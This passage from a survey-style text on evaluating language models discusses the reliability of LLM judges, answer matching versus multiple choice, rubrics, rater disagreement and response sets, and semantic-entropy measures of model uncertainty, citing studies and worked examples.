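Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement, $p$ and $q$ are the shares of answers that the two graders mark right, and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The scorer that marks everything right gets $P_e = 0.745$ and $\pi = -0.18$, which is slightly worse than chance. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for chance in a similar way.

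Automatic scores can correlate highly with human scores without agreeing with them. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5's marks for 56 student projects had a correlation of 0.74 with those of teaching assistants, the highest of seven models, but were on average 41 points lower out of 100. Such marks would be useful for ranking students, but not for deciding who passes.

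The sample also has to resemble the outputs the score will later be used on. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, compared an LLM judge's scores for the correctness of the result with human scores. The correlation was 0.76 for solutions written by people but 0.62 for those written by models. Human grades contain mistakes too. *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) examined the largest gaps between human and AI marks and found that some came from clerical errors by the humans.

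### Multiple choice and answer matching

Many benchmarks use multiple-choice questions to avoid grading free text. To measure how much the options alone reveal about the answer, Chandak and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option without seeing the question, then tested it on items it hadn't trained on.

| Benchmark | Chance (%) | Accuracy without the question (%) |
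|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50 | 83 |
| GoldenSwag | 25 | 93 |
| MMLU | 25 | 39 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 41 |
| SuperGPQA | 10 | 34 |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10 | 51 |

The options in a multiple-choice test can contain clues to the answer. In one MMLU-Pro item, the right option is "0" and the other nine all have a unit after the number. Accuracy without the question was slightly higher on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU, even though MMLU-Pro has ten options instead of four, which should make guessing harder. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the extra options. Without fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B got 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. These results don't show that models rely on the clues when they can see the question.

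Chandak and colleagues propose answer matching as an alternative. The model answers the question without seeing any options, and a second model, given the reference answer, decides whether the two answers match. They first tested this on difficult problems from MATH, where a program can check the answers reliably.

| Method | Agreement with the program (Scott's π) |
|---|---|
| Picking the option with the highest probability | 0.07 |
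| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Judging each option true or false separately | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek V3 as a judge, without the reference | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, matching to the reference | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3, matching to the reference | 0.98 |

The tested model's measured accuracy was about 50% with the true-or-false method and about 52% with answer matching. An evaluator who saw only these averages would have thought the two methods were equally good.

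For MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, two of the researchers graded about 800 responses each. They kept only the questions that both considered specific enough to answer without options and that had a single right answer, which left 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond. Recent models that matched responses to the reference answer agreed with the graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. Models that judged responses without the reference agreed with the graders less, and multiple choice agreed less still. Over 80% of the errors by the strongest judge without the reference were wrong answers that it accepted.

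Part of this advantage is built in, because the human graders also worked from the reference answer. If a reference is wrong, the graders and the matching model will make the same mistake. The result also doesn't cover questions such as "Name a bridge in Paris", which Chandak and colleagues would have removed for having several right answers. To include that question, the test set would have to list every bridge in Paris. They also didn't test whether a model could get undeserved credit from the matcher by giving a vague answer or several answers at once.

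Model rankings changed when free-form answers replaced multiple choice. GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku moved up the rankings. R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma 3 27B fell considerably on MMLU-Pro, as did WizardLM 2 and Llama 4 Scout on GPQA-Diamond. Scores on GPQA-Diamond dropped by more than 20 points, and the best of these models, all from 2025 or earlier, got only 60%.

Later evidence on rankings is mixed. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) ranked six chatbots in the same order with either format. *ClinEdge* (2026) gave seven models six medical cases in both formats, and 16 of the 42 verdicts changed. In ten of the 16, the model passed only in the free-response version, but six of those ten came from a single case, so neither format was clearly easier. The format can evidently change individual verdicts, but it probably changes a ranking only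 when the models' scores are close.

A matching model also needs rules for answers that are neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. The grader in *SanSi* (2026) has four labels: correct, partial, hedged (several answers, one of them right) and wrong. Only "correct" earns credit, so a model can't gain by listing several possible answers. In two simple checks, the grader accepted all 9,144 answers that were identical to a reference and rejected all 499 answers that were paired with a different question.

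Automatic graders are least reliable when they use intermediate labels. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) ran four graders twice and found that verdicts such as "partial" and "cannot judge" were the least likely to be repeated. Between 79% and 89% of the answers marked "cannot judge" were correct. A grader can also be too literal. In *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval* (2026), an automated grader accepted five answers in which the model said it had found nothing relevant, then gave general advice that happened to contain the reference answer.

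### Judges without a reference answer

A judge without a reference answer has to know the answer or work it out. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (Han, Zhou and Yuan, 2026) measured how much this matters. The researchers used a program to compute the answers to 755 questions about solar cells from 45,441 records of experimental devices. Six AI systems answered the questions, and 20.4% of their 4,530 answers were right. The table shows how closely three judges agreed with the program, measured by Cohen's kappa.

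| Judge | With the reference | With retrieved documents | Question and answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.982 | 0.576 | 0.557 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.673 | 0.226 | 0.087 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.621 | 0.248 | 0.112 |

With only the question and answer, Claude Opus 5.5 gave the right verdict 84.9% of the time, while a judge that marked every answer wrong would have been right 79.6% of the time. Giving it the documents hardly helped, because eight passages can't confirm a median taken over hundreds of papers. This is a hard test for a judge without a reference, since nobody could answer such questions from memory. Even with the reference, the Qwen models did much worse than the even smaller Qwen3-1.7B had on MATH, so matching answers to a reference isn't always easy either.

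A judge can estimate overall accuracy correctly while misjudging many individual answers. When given the retrieved documents, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 33.2% of the right answers and accepted 8.9% of the wrong ones. Because wrong answers were about four times as common, these errors nearly cancelled out, and the judge's estimate of overall accuracy, 20.8%, was almost exactly right. When the two Qwen judges saw only the question and answer, they ranked a system that used no documents first, though its true accuracy of 4.2% was the lowest of the six systems.

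Repeating the grading wouldn't have exposed these errors. When Claude Opus 5.5 graded 300 answers a second time with only the question and answer, 97.3% of its verdicts stayed the same. Because a judge can repeat its errors, *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) measures a judge's consistency separately from its agreement with people.

Scores on a scale are less stable than yes-or-no verdicts, at least from older open models. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 judges rate the same responses ten times each. The most consistent judges gave their most common score only 70% to 80% of the time, and others 40% to 50%. The scores also bunched near the top. Some judges gave an average of 7 to 8 out of 10 even to responses that the dataset marked as the worse of a pair. On a five-point scale, Llama 3 70B rated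 the better response higher in 50.1% of pairs and tied the two in 42.5%.

Girrbach and colleagues reduce ties by averaging over the judge's probabilities instead of sampling one score. If a judge assigns a probability of 0.5 to a score of 7, 0.4 to 8 and 0.1 to 9, the response gets 7.6. Averaging makes the score repeatable, and it improved accuracy on pairs by up to 5 points, but a judge that scores the wrong response higher will now do so every time.

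Agreement between different LLM judges isn't strong evidence that they are accurate. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) finds that LLM judges agree with each other more than they agree with people. The gap depends on what the judges are rating. When five judges rated the quality of answers to questions about culture, their agreement with people was 88% as high as people's agreement with each other. On two more subjective rubrics, it was only 58% and 66% as high.

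### Rubrics and tests

A rubric replaces one overall judgment with a list of requirements, which a judge checks one at a time. Rubrics suit tasks with no reference answer. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers. An author of each paper set the requirements for its follow-ups, and GPT-6 Astra judged them. The researchers then asked the scientists to criticise some of the follow-ups and compared their criticisms with GPT-6 Astra's verdicts.

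| Question to the scientist | Criticisms | Covered by the rubric (%) | Judge agreed, where covered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did it meet the goal? | 41 | 100 | 100 |
| What are its major weaknesses? | 133 | 94 | 83 |
| Is it near the original paper's standard? | 73 | 75 | 64 |

The judge did best on what the scientists had written down in advance and worst on general quality. No submission met every condition, so even the perfect agreement in the first row doesn't show that the judge would recognise a complete success.

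Narrow requirements make judging more repeatable. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a judge gave the same verdict in all five runs on 99.2% of 510 rubric items. But when a submission has to pass every item, a changed verdict on one item can change the overall grade. If a rubric had 40 equally stable items that varied independently, at least one verdict would change in about 27% of submissions. In Lee and colleagues' study, GPT-6 Astra gave the same overall grade in all four runs for 86.5% of submissions, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 57.7%.

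A clearer rubric doesn't necessarily improve an LLM judge's verdicts. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clarifying rubrics without consulting human grades led LLM judges to agree more with each other but no more with people.

If a program can check what matters, evaluators can test the output and ignore its wording. Testing can also be easier than matching. Chandak and colleagues give the example of a task that asks for a network with a certain shortest distance between two points. Many networks would be acceptable, and measuring the distance is simpler than comparing the output with each of them. The tests still have to check the right things, and many of the tests in SWE-bench did not.

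### Options scored by their wording

Evaluators often score pretrained models by comparing the probabilities they give to the listed options. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* shows how to tell whether surface form competition, the division of an answer's probability among its wordings, could have changed a model's choice. In its example, a person wants to submerge themselves in water, and the options are a puddle and a whirlpool bath. Suppose the model gives "whirlpool bath" 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, which leaves 0.10 for all other text. Even if all of that went to other words for a puddle, the total would be only 0.45. In general, competition can't change the choice if

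$$1 - \sum_{\ell} P(\ell) \;<\; P(\text{top option}) - P(\text{second option})$$

where the sum runs over the listed options. Labelling the options with letters in the prompt, and asking for a letter, moves almost all the probability to the options and so nearly removes the competition. If competition were the main cause of mistakes, accuracy should rise as well. On MMLU, the correlation between accuracy and the probability on the options was 0.98 for text-davinci-003 and 1.00 for FLAN-T5, which had both learned to follow instructions. It was −0.84 for OPT 30B and for GPT-3 curie, which had only learned to predict text and did best when the prompt contained just the question.

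To test the effect of wording, Janeiro and colleagues replaced only the right option with its most probable paraphrase. This raised accuracy on ARC, a set of school science questions, by about 8 to 14 points, but the test favours the right answer by design. Their method, ParaEval, gives every option several wordings and scores each option by its most probable one. With ParaEval, accuracy hardly improved. The English model with 1 billion parameters rose from 33.5% to 34.4% on MMLU but fell from 44.4% to 41.3% on HellaSwag, apparently because some wrong options had been easy to dismiss for their clumsy wording.

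ParaEval made comparisons between models fairer. It cut the English model's lead over its Spanish counterpart on MMLU from 2.7 points to 0.5. An older correction, which divides an option's probability by its probability without the question, had reduced a 5.3-point lead on ARC-Easy by less than a point. Wording therefore seems to distort the differences between models more than it lowers their scores overall.

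### Different wordings of the same intent

Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, test models without an answer key. They ask whether prompts with the same intent get equally valued responses, and whether prompts with different intents get different ones. An evaluator assigns a value $v$ to each response, such as the number it contains. After rescaling so that the total variance is 1, the variance splits into three parts:

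$$\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_I\big(E[v \mid I]\big)}_{\text{IS}} + \underbrace{E_I\big[\mathrm{Var}_{p \mid I}(E[v \mid p])\big]}_{\text{AS}} + \underbrace{E\big[\mathrm{Var}(v \mid p)\big]}_{\text{MU}} = 1$$

Here $I$ is the intent and $p$ is the prompt. Intent sensitivity (IS) is the variation between intents, articulation sensitivity (AS) is the variation between wordings of one intent, and model uncertainty (MU) is what remains when the same prompt is repeated. The Intent Comprehension Index is the harmonic mean of IS and IS/(IS + AS), which simplifies to

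$$\text{ICI} = \frac{2\,\text{IS}}{1 + \text{IS} + \text{AS}}$$

If intent accounts for half of the variance and wording for a tenth, the index is 1/1.6, or about 0.63.

Kunievsky and Evans used questions about topics such as travel and personal finance that call for a numerical estimate. They changed the details of each question to create 12 intents, produced ten wordings by translating the prompts through several languages and back, and sampled 25 responses to each prompt. Intent explained about 20% of the variance in answers for Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and about 50% for Llama 3.3 70B and two Gemma 3 models. Gemma 3 12B nearly matched Llama 3.3 70B. The larger models were also more sensitive to wording, while much of the variation in the small models' answers was random.

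The index doesn't measure correctness, as Kunievsky and Evans acknowledge. A model that always gave half of a bridge's true length, however the user worded the question, would score a perfect 1. The index also falls when a model varies its answers to the same prompt. Such variation is a fault for "How long is the Pont Neuf?" but not for "Name a bridge in Paris". The test prompts spell out the task, so a high score doesn't show that a model can work out what a user has left unsaid. A model that took every wording of "How long is the bridge?" to mean the Pont Neuf would look perfectly consistent to an evaluator but be wrong for everyone who meant another bridge.

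## When careful human raters disagree

Evaluators check most automatic scores against human ratings, usually after combining several people's ratings of each item into one. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) had 15 people rate the quality of model-written analogies, averaged the ratings for each item, and found a correlation of 0.66 between these averages and an LLM judge's scores. On a five-point scale, an average of 3 can mean that everyone found an analogy mediocre or that half the raters loved it and half hated it. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) compares its judge with the consensus of three raters, even though one task asked the raters how funny they personally found an acronym.

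A majority vote helps to remove mistakes when raters disagree because one of them misread the item. But when they all read it carefully and more than one answer is defensible, the vote discards a correct answer.

Asking the same question again doesn't cleanly show whether a rater was careless or found both answers reasonable. *Rating Roulette* (2025) points out that studies of LLM judges often leave out self-reliability, which is how often a human or LLM rater gives the same rating twice. A careless rater may have low self-reliability, but so may a person who finds both answers reasonable and chooses "yes" one day and "no" the next. Asking for every answer the person considers reasonable, and checking whether that list stays the same, is more informative.

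### Scoring with more than one valid answer

The 2024 framework by Guerdan and colleagues uses the example of a rater who must decide whether "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. An American might take "Cheesehead" as a fond name for a fan of the Green Bay Packers football team and answer no. A Dutch rater might know it as a slur from the Second World War and answer yes.

The framework separates the wording of the task, the human ratings and the model's response. Raters see only the wording, so each has to supply an interpretation, often from their own culture. The valid response set, $V$, holds every response that is correct under at least one reasonable interpretation. For the Cheesehead item it is {yes, no}. The usual score is the probability that the model's response $Y$ equals the raters' combined answer $R$, whereas the framework counts any valid response:

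$$\text{usual score} = P(Y = R), \qquad \text{true score} = P(Y \in V)$$

Suppose a model labels 100 statements, and either label is reasonable for 20 of them. The model gets 72 of the 80 clear statements right and matches the majority of raters on 10 of the other 20. Scoring it against the majority label gives 82%, but its true score is 92%, because either label should count as correct for the 20 ambiguous statements.

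In simulations with randomly generated data, the usual score was too low, and the error grew with the share of items that had several valid answers. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because if the majority's answer is valid, accepting other answers as well can raise a score but never lower it. The simulations don't show how large the error is on any real benchmark.

An evaluator who can't work out every valid response set can still put limits on the true score. In the example, someone who knows only that 20 unidentified statements are open to interpretation can't rule out that all 18 mismatches are acceptable, so the true score lies between 82% and 100%. Someone who knows which 20 can narrow the range to 82% to 92%. Guerdan and colleagues suggest finding such items by looking for low agreement between raters, but this would also pick up items that raters often get wrong.

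The true score is as lenient as the any-answer rule for AmbigQA, because a model can get credit for an open item without identifying it as open. Someone also still has to decide which interpretations are reasonable.

### How tie-breaking can reverse a majority

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of collecting the ratings that evaluators use to choose an LLM judge. Under forced choice, the rater picks one option, while with a response set they select every option they consider reasonable.

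Suppose ten careful people judge whether a comment is toxic. Two think only "yes" is reasonable, two think only "no" is, and six think both are. Under forced choice, the six have to break a tie. The vote is 8 to 2 that the comment is toxic if they all lean towards "yes", and 8 to 2 that it isn't if they all lean towards "no". The response sets are the same in both cases, with eight people accepting "yes" and eight accepting "no".

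To convert response sets into votes, let $f$ be the share of the undecided raters who vote "yes":

$$\begin{pmatrix}\text{votes for yes}\\ \text{votes for no}\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0 & f\\ 0 & 1 & 1-f\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.2\\ 0.2\\ 0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

The right column gives the shares of raters who accept only "yes", only "no", and both. When $f = 0$, 20% vote "yes".

The response sets can't be calculated from the votes alone. A group in which two people accept only "yes", eight accept only "no" and nobody is undecided would also vote 20% "yes" and 80% "no". More raters wouldn't help, so this is another case of non-identifiability. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, proves that even error-free votes determine the response sets only if the task is fully specified, meaning that it has an option for every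 response set a rater might want to give. A yes/no task becomes fully specified if it adds "maybe" and tells raters to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable.

Otherwise, the evaluator also needs $\beta$, the probability that someone who voted "no" would also accept "yes". If all six undecided raters vote "no", $\beta$ is 6/8, or 0.75. The share of people who accept "yes" is then 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.8, which is correct.

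### Choosing between two judges

Suppose a website blocks a comment when at least half of people would consider "toxic" a reasonable verdict. The site wants to replace its human raters with one of two LLM judges. The six undecided people vote "not toxic". Judge A is never undecided. Judge B has the same response sets as the people but votes "toxic" when both answers seem reasonable. The percentages for the judges come from asking each one many times.

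| | People | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes "toxic" under forced choice | 20% | 20% | 80% |
| Accepts "toxic" as reasonable | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Accepts "not toxic" as reasonable | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Same majority vote as people | | Yes | No |
| KL divergence between votes (bits) | | 0 | 1.2 |
| Squared error on response sets | | 0.36 | 0 |
| Decision on the comment | Block | Allow | Block |

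Judge A looks perfect on the votes but makes the wrong decision. Most studies use categorical measures such as Cohen's kappa, which compare the judge's most common vote with the people's. Distributional measures such as KL divergence are better when people are divided because they keep the split in the votes, but they still favour Judge A in this example. The squared error is the sum of the squared differences between the shares in the second and third rows, so it doesn't depend on how anyone breaks ties.

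Guerdan and colleagues compared these measures on 11 rating tasks with nine commercial models as judges. The tasks included rating the toxicity of online comments, the fluency and accuracy of summaries, and whether one sentence follows from another. Each judge rated every item ten times in each format. For each measure, the researchers took the top-ranked judge and checked how closely its filtering decisions matched people's, or how well it estimated how common a property was.

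In the worst case, the judge chosen from forced-choice ratings performed 31% worse than the one chosen from response sets. In the earlier version's results, the usual measure sometimes picked the best judge, for example on one of the sentence tasks. But on the fluency of summaries, one distributional measure favoured GPT-3.5 Turbo over Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and choosing it added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries.

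The main weakness of this experiment is that the human response sets are hypothetical. The existing datasets contained only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues assumed values of $\beta$ for people and varied them over the range they had measured in the LLM judges. On fluency alone, the judges' values ran from 0.1 to 0.53. If the human value is below about 0.2 or 0.3, choosing a judge by one form of the KL divergence works almost as well as choosing by response sets. The 31% is therefore good evidence that the usual method can fail badly, but we can't infer much from it about how badly the method fails with real raters.

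Simulations with 50 artificial judges clarify the cause. The measures did about equally well when people and judges tended to break ties in the same direction, but the categorical measures often chose poor judges when the directions differed. Simulated carelessness harmed the ranking of judges less, although errors that leaned towards one answer distorted estimates of how common a property was.

### Judging responses against written rules

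In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested how much room for disagreement remains when raters have a long written document rather than a one-line question about toxicity. They used the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave, and generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two worthwhile values. In one, a user wants a paragraph stating, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely save 50% on IT costs.

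Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. A language model scored from 0 to 6 how far each answer favoured or opposed each value. On more than 70,000 requests the models diverged substantially. Three LLM judges (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) then read the whole Model Spec and decided whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with it.

On 17.9% of the requests where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly, the judges' majority verdict was that all five answers complied. One user asked how to build a weapon for self-defence from household items. Every model refused, but some suggested other ways to stay safe and others offered nothing. Zhang and colleagues see this as a gap in the rules, which don't distinguish a good answer from a merely permitted one. That seems right here, because the refusals that suggested alternatives are plainly more useful.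 But not every such case need be a gap, since a company may be content with several different answers, just as someone who asks for a bridge in Paris is content with any of several bridges.

The judges also disagreed with one another. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of 5,000 answers as non-compliant or ambiguous, o3 flagged 35.5% and Gemini 36.5%. Overall agreement was moderate (Fleiss' kappa of 0.42). In one case, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change. The model supplied one, which o3 rated compliant because it contained nothing false. Claude 4 Sonnet judged that leaving out well-established theories breaks the requirement to be factually accurate. On a question about how banks assess loans, Claude accepted an educational example, but o3 judged that it needed a disclaimer saying it wasn't professional financial advice.

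How researchers settle such disagreements can greatly change the result. By majority vote, all five answers failed on 9.7% of the requests where the OpenAI models differed most. The figure rose to 49.4% when an objection from any one judge was enough to fail an answer.

Zhang and colleagues examined the disagreements and attributed most of them to different interpretations of the rules rather than mistakes. The kappa of 0.42 measures agreement between language models, and people with the same document might agree more or less often. The requests were designed to be difficult, so the percentages don't apply to ordinary conversations.

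### Tighter instructions or recorded disagreement

Zhang and colleagues use disagreement between judges to find what needs fixing in the rules. Where judges disagree, the rule writers can define a term, add an example or cover an exception. The homeschooling case would be easier to judge if the rules specified whether leaving something out can make an answer inaccurate. This approach works well when the rule writers know what they want but haven't written it down. AmbiEnt provides a precedent, since crowd workers agreed far more often after its creators rewrote the ambiguous sentences.

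However, raters can agree on a bad rule. Guerdan and colleagues describe an instruction to label a comment derogatory if it contains any word from a fixed list. Careful raters would all give the same answer, but if the list were poor, their answers would be little help in identifying derogatory comments. Evaluators also cannot just delete the difficult items, as they do in answer matching when a question has several right answers. Many people consider judgments of harm inherently subjective, so a test of harm without those items would miss much of what it is meant to measure.

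Other researchers therefore keep the disagreement as data, an approach known as perspectivism. If most American raters find "Cheesehead" friendly and most Dutch raters find it insulting, the result of a majority vote mainly depends on which country supplied more raters. Recording the split preserves the minority's view, but the split still depends on whom the researchers recruited, and some of it may be error. Guerdan and colleagues raise this objection to training models on the raw distribution of ratings. They also discuss a method that predicts how each member of a population would rate an item and then takes a weighted average. Whoever chooses the weights decides how much each member's opinion counts.

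A website must eventually block a comment or leave it up, even if the ratings preserve disagreement. But preserving it lets the site choose openly what share of people must find a comment toxic before it acts. Under forced choice, the raters' tie-breaking habits partly determine that threshold without anyone noticing. Guerdan and colleagues (2025) combine the two approaches, recommending that evaluators specify the task fully where possible and collect response sets where it isn't.

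Response sets can take more effort to collect when there are many options, because a rater has to consider each one separately. With two or three options they may save effort, because raters no longer have to agonise over a tie. The number of possible sets also grows quickly, from three non-empty sets with two options to 31 with a five-point scale. The summary ratings in the 2025 study used a five-point scale with eight raters per item, too few to estimate how often people would choose each of the 31 sets, so the researchers reduced the scale to two options. The method doesn't cover continuous scores, such as a mark out of 100.

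Whichever format the evaluator uses, several people have to rate each item. The simulations suggest that one to three ratings per item are usually too few to capture how people differ. Infinity-Chat, a collection of open-ended requests, has 25 ratings per rated item. At that rate, 200 items would need 5,000 ratings, compared with 600 at three per item. An evaluator who already has forced-choice data can save money by collecting both kinds of rating for a small sample and using it to estimate $\beta$. In the 2025 experiments, a sample of 100 or 200 paired ratings (the earlier version gives both numbers) worked almost as well as complete response sets, although the researchers had simulated those ratings too. Offering a clearly defined "maybe" might cost even less, since in the simulations one rating per item on a fully specified task worked as well for choosing judges as three on an underspecified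 one.

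## Sampling a model's answers to measure its uncertainty

Sampling several answers to the same question can show where a model is inconsistent, just as collecting several ratings shows where people disagree. If a question has one right answer and ten sampled replies conflict, some must be wrong. Many measures of uncertainty therefore treat disagreement among a model's samples as a warning that its answer may be wrong.

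### Semantic entropy

Comparing the samples as strings would exaggerate the disagreement, because a model can word one answer in many ways. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced a measure called semantic entropy that compares meanings instead:

1. Sample several answers to the same question. Fewer than 20 are often enough.
2. Use a small model trained to judge entailment to check whether two answers imply each other. If they do, put them in the same group. The checker also sees the question, because "Paris" on its own states nothing.
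3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group. If the model's developer doesn't reveal probabilities, use each group's share of the samples.
4. Compute the entropy of the groups, where $p(c)$ is the probability of group $c$:

$$\text{SE} = -\sum_c p(c)\,\ln p(c)$$

Suppose someone asks for the oldest bridge still standing in Paris and gets ten differently worded replies. Five name the Pont Neuf, which is right, three name the Pont Marie and two name the Pont Royal. Using shares of the samples, the semantic entropy is

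$$-(0.5\ln 0.5 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.2\ln 0.2) \approx 1.03 \text{ nats}$$

The entropy would be $\ln 10$, or about 2.30 nats, if every wording counted as a separate answer, and zero if all ten replies named the same bridge.

The result also depends on the sampling temperature. If each answer were a single token, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would reduce the entropy in this example from 1.03 to 0.85 without changing the model.

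Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on OPT, a family of models from 2022, using the quiz questions in TriviaQA and a set of questions about passages. It was better than comparable measures at predicting which answers were right, and its lead grew with model size. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Farquhar and colleagues used it to detect hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements.

### When answers don't form neat groups

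Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 outputs by hand and found that the entailment checker judged equivalence correctly 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on the passages.

Some mistakes also make the groups depend on the order of the answers. To save time, the method compares each new answer with only one member of each group. This assumes that judgments are transitive, so that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Suppose the checker accepts the first two matches but rejects the third. If A comes first, B joins it and C is left alone, so three equally weighted answers have an entropy of 0.64. If B comes first, both of the others join it and the entropy is zero. In *Beyond Semantic Equivalence*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that the checker's judgments of implication were transitive in 97.0% of cases, so this problem does occur but is uncommon.

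Nested answers are a bigger problem. "In the 1920s" implies "in the early 20th century", but not the other way round, so the two-way test puts them in separate groups. If six samples give the first answer and four give the second, the semantic entropy is 0.67, even though the answers don't conflict.

Dong and colleagues propose adding the probability of a general answer to that of each more specific answer that implies it. They then compute the entropy of only the most specific answers and increase it if those answers contradict one another. In the example, all the probability goes to "in the 1920s" and the uncertainty is zero. If the samples were "1920" (three times), "1926" (three times) and "in the 1920s" (four times), each year would get half the probability. The entropy would be 0.69, which the method doubles to 1.39 because the two years can't both be right.

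This raised the score on Natural Questions from 0.681 to 0.752 for one model, Falcon-7B-Instruct. The score is the probability that a random wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty than a random right one, so chance is 0.5. Across all the models, question sets and metrics, the method gave the best result about half the time. It can give too much weight to a single specific answer. If nine samples are "in the 1920s" and one is "1926", the method assigns all the probability to 1926 and calculates zero uncertainty, although nine of the ten samples gave no year.

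Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, blame the entailment checker itself. It gave pairs of correct answers an average similarity of only 0.29 when one was much longer than the other, for example "It is Paris" and a full sentence naming Paris as the French capital. They trained a replacement on sampled answers to place the correct answers to a question close together and the incorrect ones further away. With it, semantic entropy's average score rose from 0.610 to 0.726 over 18 combinations of models and question sets, half of them about images.

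The gain could be smaller elsewhere, because ordinary semantic entropy did unusually badly in this experiment. It scored 0.577 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.824 in Dong and colleagues' test of Falcon-7B-Instruct. The training also assumes that all correct answers to a question mean the same thing. For "Name a bridge in Paris", it would train the replacement to treat "Pont Neuf" and "Pont des Arts" as equivalent.

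### One answer, several answers, or missing context

Even perfect grouping wouldn't show why the answers differ. If someone asks a model to name a bridge in Paris and it gives the same ten replies as before, the semantic entropy is again 1.03, but now every reply is correct.

*Why Don't You Know?*, first posted in April 2026, tests this directly with 539 matched triplets. Each has a question with one answer, a question on the same subject with several answers, and a question that lacks the context needed to answer it. GPT-5 drafted the questions and people checked them. The questions that lack context were the hardest to write. The checkers accepted 348 of 592 drafts unchanged, compared with 543 for the questions with several answers.

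The study compared 16 measures of uncertainty on five models. It imagines a system that withholds its most uncertain answers first, and scores each measure by the quality of the answers that remain. Withholding at random scores 0, and withholding the wrong answers first scores 1. For a question with missing context, only a request for clarification counts as right. These are the averages for four of the measures:

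| Measure | One answer | Several answers | One answer, plus missing context | All three kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Probability of the reply | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Model's stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

Semantic density measures how much probability the model gives to answers close in meaning to its main one. Semantic density and stated confidence did best on questions with one answer, but their performance dropped more than semantic entropy's on questions with several. All 16 measures did worse, on average, when the test included either of the other kinds of question.

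The two kinds cause opposite errors. When a question has several valid answers, a model that knows more of them can look less certain. If it knows eleven bridges and picks each equally often, its semantic entropy is $\ln 11$, or 2.40. A model that splits evenly between a right and a wrong answer to a question with only one right answer has an entropy of 0.69.

A question with missing context can instead make a model look confident. The five models asked for clarification at most 3.5% of the time, and otherwise usually settled on one reading. The study found that uncertainty was lower for these replies than for wrong answers to clear questions. If all ten replies to "How long is the bridge?" give the length of the Pont Neuf, for example, the entropy is zero. Similarly, if sampled programs all follow one reading of an incomplete description, their agreement hides the missing information.

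The average score on questions with several valid answers hides large differences between models. Semantic entropy's score fell from 0.743 to 0.237 for Llama-3.3-70B, a drop that accounts for more than 60% of the average decline. It hardly changed for Qwen-2.5-14B and rose slightly for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.611 to 0.640. The study suggests that small models may have learned only one of the valid answers and repeat it, while larger ones give several. If so, this problem could get worse as models improve.

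Results for newer models were similar. Token probabilities aren't available for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, so the study tried only five measures on them, which did not include semantic entropy. One of the five counts the groups of answers. When several answers were valid, its score fell from 0.441 to 0.182 for GPT-5.4 and from 0.340 to −0.029 for GPT-5.6, where it did no better than withholding answers at random.

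### Does uncertainty still predict anything?

Yang, Yoo and Lee (2024) had earlier reported more encouraging results in *MAQA*, a set of 2,042 questions that each require several answers, such as the judges in the first season of "Britain's Got Talent". They found that entropy and consistency between replies still helped to predict whether a model's answers were right. On general-knowledge questions, entropy's score (where chance is 50) fell from 71.8 to 64.4 for Qwen1.5-7B when questions had several answers, but only from 69.0 to 68.7 for Mistral-7B.

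However, MAQA's questions require all the correct answers at once. A model that has learned every judge's name can give the same list each time, so it doesn't have to choose among correct replies. The study also used the entropy of each answer's first token, not semantic entropy. Its results therefore don't show that semantic entropy works when a model has to name just one judge.

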